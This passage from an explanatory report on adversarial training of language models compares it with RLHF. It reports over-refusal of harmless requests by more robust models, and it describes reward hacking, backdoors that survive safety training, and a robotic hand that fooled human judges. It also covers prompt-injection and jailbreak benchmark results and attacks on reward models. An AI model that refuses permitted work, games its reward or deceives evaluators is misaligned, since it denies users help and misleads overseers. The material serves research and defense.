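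A chart discussed in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) shows results from a Gray Swan benchmark. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's card reports 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The chart also doesn't show how much adversarial training contributed to Opus 5's lower rate.

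The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser-agent scenarios, but a model that was vulnerable in 2.3% of scenarios would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 129.

Gray Swan has since published an independent tracker that shows how widely models differ in robustness. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports success rates within 15 attacks of 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Its chief scientist, Zico Kolter, warned that attackers are becoming more sophisticated and now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for real instructions. A model's score on older attacks could therefore overstate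 its resistance to current ones.

### Refusals, ability and computation

The most visible drawback of robustness is that models refuse more harmless requests. In the experiments described earlier, the increase ranged from very small with self-play to about half of simple harmless requests with WARDEN. OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless ones, so a more robust model doesn't have to be less helpful.

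However, OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users whom its systems flag as potentially high-risk. Some of those users will have legitimate reasons for asking, and an average over all users could hide how often the model refuses them. Robustness can also decline from one model to the next. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the later models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks had fallen. If this made the models stricter, they may also refuse some harmless requests near the boundary.

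Adversarial training has usually reduced general ability only modestly. Howe and colleagues found that accuracy on unaltered texts stayed the same or improved during training, though spam classification, which they tested, is a narrow skill. Training with latent perturbations slightly lowered Llama-3's score for general knowledge.

Larger models may lose less capability from adversarial training. Canale cites research in which RLHF reduced the abilities of models below about 10 billion parameters but improved those of models with 13 and 52 billion. Nobody has established whether adversarial training follows the same pattern. System cards don't show whether it does, because gains from other training can hide a loss. For example, Astra scored 64.7 on a test of professional health questions and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5, but Astra might have scored higher without its robustness training.

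The computation required ranges from trivial to very large. In Howe and colleagues' spam experiment, adversarial training with only 0.001% of the computation used for pretraining cut the success rate of attacks of one strength from 50% to under 10%. OpenAI, by contrast, used a very large amount of computation to train GPT-Red. The company can use this attacker to train several models, but it will have to keep improving the attacker as those models learn to resist it.

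### Behaviour that the attacks don't trigger

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that adversarial training can leave a backdoor in place while making it harder to notice. Canale tested a simpler form of safety training on Qwen2.5 models with a backdoor. When the trainer knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor. When the trainer didn't know the trigger, the training failed at four of the five model sizes. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour, because the test may never have included the trigger.

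### One layer among several

Developers combine adversarial training with other defenses. A classifier can block a suspicious request before the model answers it, and another can check the answer before the user sees it. OpenAI describes a system for preventing cyber abuse that combines trained refusals with safety classifiers, later analysis of users' activity, and action against the people responsible. On this view, training only has to stop enough attacks for the other layers to handle the rest.

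Adding a classifier to an adversarially trained model can reduce the number of attacks that succeed. If 2% of attacks get past the model's training and the classifier misses 10% of those, only 0.2% succeed. But an attacker who adapts will look for prompts that defeat both, so the classifier may miss far more than 10% of the attacks that reach it.

Anthropic tested its safeguards with an attacker that had 100 attempts in each browser environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded. Earlier safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. The improved safeguards also cut the rate for Sonnet 4.5 from 13.8% to 1.9%, so they protected a less robust model almost as well. Safeguards were much less effective over many attempts for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, where 57.1% of attacks still succeeded by the 200th attempt.

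When a developer changes several defenses at once, the result can't show how much training contributed. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attackers recovered Astra's private reasoning in 54.0% of attempts, compared with 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had updated the model's training, its classifiers and its API protections. To measure each one's contribution, OpenAI would have to repeat the attack without it, letting the attacker adapt again each time.

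## How does adversarial training differ from reinforcement learning from human feedback?

Discriminator training and RLHF, the standard way to fit a language model to people's preferences, both train a scorer on pairs of answers and then train the policy to get high scores. They differ mainly in where the labels come from and whether the scorer keeps learning while the policy trains.

### RLHF step by step

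The trainer usually starts from a model that has already been fine-tuned on demonstrations. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, divide the rest of the procedure into three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to each prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. The trainer fits a reward model to these choices. This is typically a language model with an extra output that gives each answer a single score.
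3. The policy trains by reinforcement learning to get high scores, with a KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model.

The second step relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. It takes the probability that a person prefers one answer to another to be $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice:

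$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{preferred}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

### One prompt, two labels

Suppose the prompt asks why we have leap years. Answer A explains that the Earth takes about 365.24 days to orbit the Sun, and answer B says only that the calendar needs correcting. In RLHF, the policy generates both answers, and a person chooses A. If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, it assigns that choice a probability of 0.73, and its loss is 0.31. The update then widens the gap between the two scores.

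In GAD, the distillation method in which a student model learns from GPT-5-Chat, A would be the teacher's answer and B the student's. With the same scores, the discriminator's loss is again 0.31 and the update goes in the same direction. But the label now records that A came from the teacher, whereas in RLHF it recorded that a person preferred A.

This difference matters when the student writes the better answer. Suppose the teacher claims that every fourth year is a leap year, while the student correctly adds that 1900 wasn't one. The scores are still 2 for the teacher and 1 for the student. A well-informed person would choose the student's answer, so the loss in RLHF would be 1.31 and the update would raise the student's score relative to the teacher's. In GAD the loss stays at 0.31, and the update raises the teacher's score relative to the student's, even though the teacher is wrong. A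 single pair has little influence, and a discriminator may still learn to reward accuracy if the teacher is usually more accurate, but it has no way to learn that this answer was an exception.

The methods also differ in when they train the model that scores answers. Standard RLHF fits its reward model once and then freezes it, while GAD updates its discriminator on the student's newest answers throughout training.

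| | RLHF | Discriminator | Adversarial critic | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the signal | People's choices between answers | Whether a text comes from the reference source | Alleged faults that a verifier confirms | Prompts on which a judge finds that the model failed |
| Human labour | Comparing answers | Writing or collecting reference texts | Building the verifier | Defining bad behaviour, and sometimes writing attacks |
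| Does the scorer or opponent keep learning? | Usually not | Usually | Usually | Often |
| Ideal outcome | The answers people like best, within the limits of the KL penalty | Outputs that nobody can tell from the references | No faults left to find | No attack succeeds, and harmless requests still get answers |
| Typical failure | High scores for answers people wouldn't like | Copied style and lost variety | False objections and shared blind spots | Weakness to new attacks, and needless refusals |

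In adversarial training, the discriminator's loss falls when the policy's answers score below the references, so its objective is directly opposed to the policy's. A reward model's loss falls when it correctly predicts people's choices, whether the policy's answers are good or bad, so it isn't really an opponent, even if the trainer keeps updating it.

### Training against a fixed reward model

A policy that trains for long enough against a fixed reward model tends to find answers that the model overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the classic measurements of this effect. Collecting human judgments throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller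 reward models on most of those labels. They then trained the policy on a small model's scores while tracking the scores from the gold model.

The small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell, which researchers call over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, for example, the gain peaks at 1.8 when $d$ is about 4.5 and is back to zero when $d$ is about 12.

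Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, so it limited the damage without making the reward model more reliable. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on the preference pairs.

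Collecting more comparisons in advance is a slow remedy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much the true reward can improve. It grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the trainer allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, so it raises the limit by only 41%, and only if the trainer also lets the policy move further. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. But the derivation assumes that the trainer chooses the pairs without knowing anything about the answers' quality. It therefore doesn't settle how much a trainer could gain from comparisons aimed at the policy's current mistakes.

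### Does a learning opponent prevent reward hacking?

Chi and colleagues compared fixed and co-trained discriminators in GAD. For the fixed version, they fine-tuned a student model on a teacher model's answers, froze the student, and trained a discriminator on its outputs for two passes through the data. They then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward model. After about 300 training steps, the student began to hack the reward, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that were very unlike the teacher's. When the discriminator was instead trained alongside the student, they report that training stayed stable for thousands of steps with no sign of hacking.

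This is good evidence that the discriminator had to keep learning, but it isn't a comparison with RLHF. The frozen discriminator had learned only to tell one student's answers from one teacher's. A reward model fitted to people's choices among varied answers might take longer to exploit. The evidence of hacking is also mainly answer length, but a student could exploit a discriminator without writing longer answers. The main results can't rule out a length problem either, because Chi and colleagues selected versions whose answers had an acceptable length.

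A more recent study of fixed judges is consistent with this. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. The policy kept writing new pairs of stories, a judge picked the better of each pair, and the policy learned from these verdicts by DPO. In one run, the policy and the judge each had 4 billion parameters, and the judge reasoned before giving its verdict. A separate, larger judge rated the policy's stories on the Elo scale used in chess. The policy's rating climbed to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the best version would beat the last one about 85% of the time. By then, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge had a higher rating, 542.

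The rating isn't fully independent, because the larger judge was trained on Reddit votes on human stories and the smaller judges were trained on its verdicts. Raychev and colleagues also found that some fixed judges fail more than others. Across eight matched settings, policies lost an average of 130 points from their peak with judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, and 60 with judges that gave a verdict straight away. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test also didn't predict how well it would train a policy. One that was 79.2% accurate produced a better policy than a later version that was 82.3% accurate.

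These runs suggest that training on fresh outputs isn't enough to prevent hacking. The policy's stories were new at every step, but the judge never learned from them. Raychev and colleagues didn't test a judge that kept learning, so their study doesn't show whether one would have stopped the decline.

A policy can also earn high ratings while its outputs lose variety. In one setting with a judge that didn't reason first, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated version had the same opening line. A judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect that a line recurs across the rest. A discriminator trained on human stories could learn that the line almost always comes from the model, much as VARL's discriminator learned to penalise tampering with tests once it became common.

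Continuing to train the critic helps only if the new labels carry information. When researchers replaced the verifier's labels in RLAC with random ones, the critic kept training, but the generator ended up no more accurate than before.

### Refreshing the reward model

The scorer in RLHF can also keep learning. In iterated RLHF, people compare answers from the newest policy, and the trainer fits a new reward model before training the policy again. Wolf and colleagues tested four such rounds with a small policy of 410 million parameters. A larger reward model stood in for people, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and labelled answers to 1,000 prompts in each round.

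In the first round, the policy's true score fell below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the fine-tuned model still scored above zero at that divergence. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because it provided four times as much data. But reward models that used only the latest round's comparisons also did much better than the first reward model, with no more data, which is good evidence that fresh labels themselves help.

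The gains levelled off after three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after four. Policies did best when each round restarted from the original fine-tuned model. If they continued from the previous round instead, they often couldn't recover once they had learned to exploit a reward model, even when the next one was better. This was partly because their outputs had become less varied, so there were few alternatives for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

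In iterated RLHF, the scorer adapts to the policy, which is also the main practical advantage of a discriminator. Unlike a discriminator, the scorer isn't trained to score the policy's answers as inferior, but people have to supply new comparisons in every round.

### Attacking the reward model

An attacker can look for a reward model's mistakes before the policy exploits them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, do this with a method called Adv-RM. They train a language model to write answers that the target reward model $R_1$ overrates, and use a second reward model, $R_2$, to detect them. If $R_1$ rates an answer above the average for ordinary answers to that prompt, the attacker's reward is

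$$R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)$$

with $\lambda$ between 8 and 12. Any other answer gets a lower reward. Suppose $\lambda$ is 10 and an ordinary answer scores 0 on average. An answer that scores 1 from $R_1$ and −0.5 from $R_2$ earns the attacker 6, while one that scores 1 from both earns −9. The attacker therefore looks for answers on which the two models disagree sharply.

The attacks exposed faults in leading reward models. One model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation. In a test with human judges, 79% to 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the reward model.

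Bukharin and colleagues then paired about 1,000 of these bad answers with ordinary ones, labelled the ordinary ones as better, and trained a new reward model on the enlarged dataset. This required no new human labels. After two rounds, the attacker no longer found successful attacks. Policies trained with this reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary RLHF.

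The best policy was only slightly better than before, so the main benefit was more stable training, which still matters when a trainer can't tell exactly when to stop. The method took about three times as much computation as standard RLHF (672 GPU hours compared with 224). It also misses any bad answer that both reward models score too highly, just as a critic can miss an error it shares with the generator. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the final policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety among the attacks.

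### Using both kinds of label

A scorer can also learn from human preferences and reference answers together. In *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023), the reward model's loss has two Bradley–Terry terms, one for people's choices between answers and one for pairs in which a reference answer counts as better than the policy's own, as in GAD. The policy and the reward model train in turn. The researchers tested how often each reward model agreed with people's choices on new pairs.

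| Labels used to train the reward model | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|
| Human preferences only | 63.0 |
| Reference answers only | 56.6 |
| Both | 66.7 |

The reward model trained only on reference answers did little better than guessing. A scorer can therefore learn to recognise where an answer came from and still predict poorly what people prefer. But reference answers did help when added to human preferences. Extra training on the same human preferences reached only 63.5%, so the improvement didn't come merely from training for longer.

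The adversarial game required no new human preferences, but it used reference answers from GPT-4, a much stronger model than the 7-billion-parameter policies in the experiment. Some of the gain therefore came from GPT-4's ability, and the results might be weaker for a policy that had no stronger model to learn from.

### Preferences that go in circles

Nash learning from human feedback uses a game to solve a different problem, the inability of a single score to represent every pattern of preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three equally large groups of people and three answers, which we can call short, detailed and funny. The first group prefers detailed to short, the second prefers short to funny, and the third prefers funny to detailed. Each group chooses at random between the two answers in each of the other pairs.

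Across the whole population, people then prefer detailed answers to short ones, short answers to funny ones, and funny answers to detailed ones, each two-thirds of the time. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because each answer would need a higher score than the one it beats, which is impossible in a cycle. If the first group is slightly smaller than the others, a reward model gives the short answer a slightly higher score than the other two. A policy that only maximises this score will always write short answers, even though people would prefer a detailed one in nearly two-thirds of comparisons.

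Munos and colleagues therefore replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two answers and estimates the probability $P$ that a person would prefer the first. The policy they look for solves

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

where $\pi'$ is a rival policy. In the example with equal groups, the solution is to write each kind of answer a third of the time, which wins half of its comparisons against any rival. Slightly changing the size of the groups changes this mixture only slightly. Each user still gets a style at random, though, instead of the one that user would have chosen.

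In practice, the rival is a version of the policy itself. In one of Munos and colleagues' algorithms, it is a blend of the current policy and the original one. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that a simpler form of self-play may be unstable and added a step to stabilise it.

This game has a different purpose from GAD's. The rival tries to write answers that people would like better, and it isn't rewarded for exposing the preference model's mistakes. If the preference model overrates long answers, both policies can learn to write them. A rival that learns therefore doesn't protect against reward hacking when the preference model stays fixed.

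### Attack prompts in RLHF

The methods described so far change how the trainer scores answers, but an adversary can also change which prompts the policy trains on. In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024), an adversarial model writes prompts on which the policy's answers get low rewards, and the policy trains to answer them better. The adversary also earns a reward for varying its prompts. *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (2025) also combines an adversary with repeated rounds of preference training.

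This makes RLHF adversarial, but people's preferences still determine what counts as a good answer. The attacker determines which prompts the policy practices on more. The weak point is again the reward model. Unusual prompts may be unlike the ones people labelled, so the attacker could find prompts where the reward model gives a good answer a low score. Training on those prompts would make the policy worse.

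### What each kind of label can teach

The strongest argument for RLHF is that a person can recognise an answer that is better than any demonstration. A reader may see that one explanation is clearer than another without being able to write either, and RLHF can reinforce the clearer one even if nothing like it appears in the demonstrations. In adversarial training, an ideal discriminator would instead push the policy back towards the reference texts, including their faults.

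There is little direct evidence on how much this advantage matters. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* offers a partial comparison, using other reward models to score the final policies. DPO, using a reward model trained on human preferences, did better than fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers, scoring 2.45 against 2.31 for the stronger of two starting models. A second preference method, RRHF, mostly did worse than fine-tuning, although the paper's text describes both methods as better. The scoring models were also trained on human preferences, which probably favored the preference methods. The comparison used ordinary fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how well training with a discriminator would have worked on the same answers.

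Adversarial training usually needs fewer human judgements, but whether it saves labour depends on where its references come from. GPT-5-Chat generated GAD's references, so people didn't have to write them. Writing a reference takes a person much more effort than choosing between two finished answers. Adversarial training saves the most labour when good texts already exist, or when a program can check the work, as RLAC's verifier did. The trained model then depends on the quality of those texts or checks.

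Human judges can also be fooled. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The judges approved, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have rewarded the trick. Experiments that replace people with a gold reward model can't measure this kind of error, because the gold model's scores are correct by definition. More comparisons from the same viewpoint wouldn't correct it. The judges would need better information, such as a second camera angle or a critic that points out the gap between the hand and the ball.
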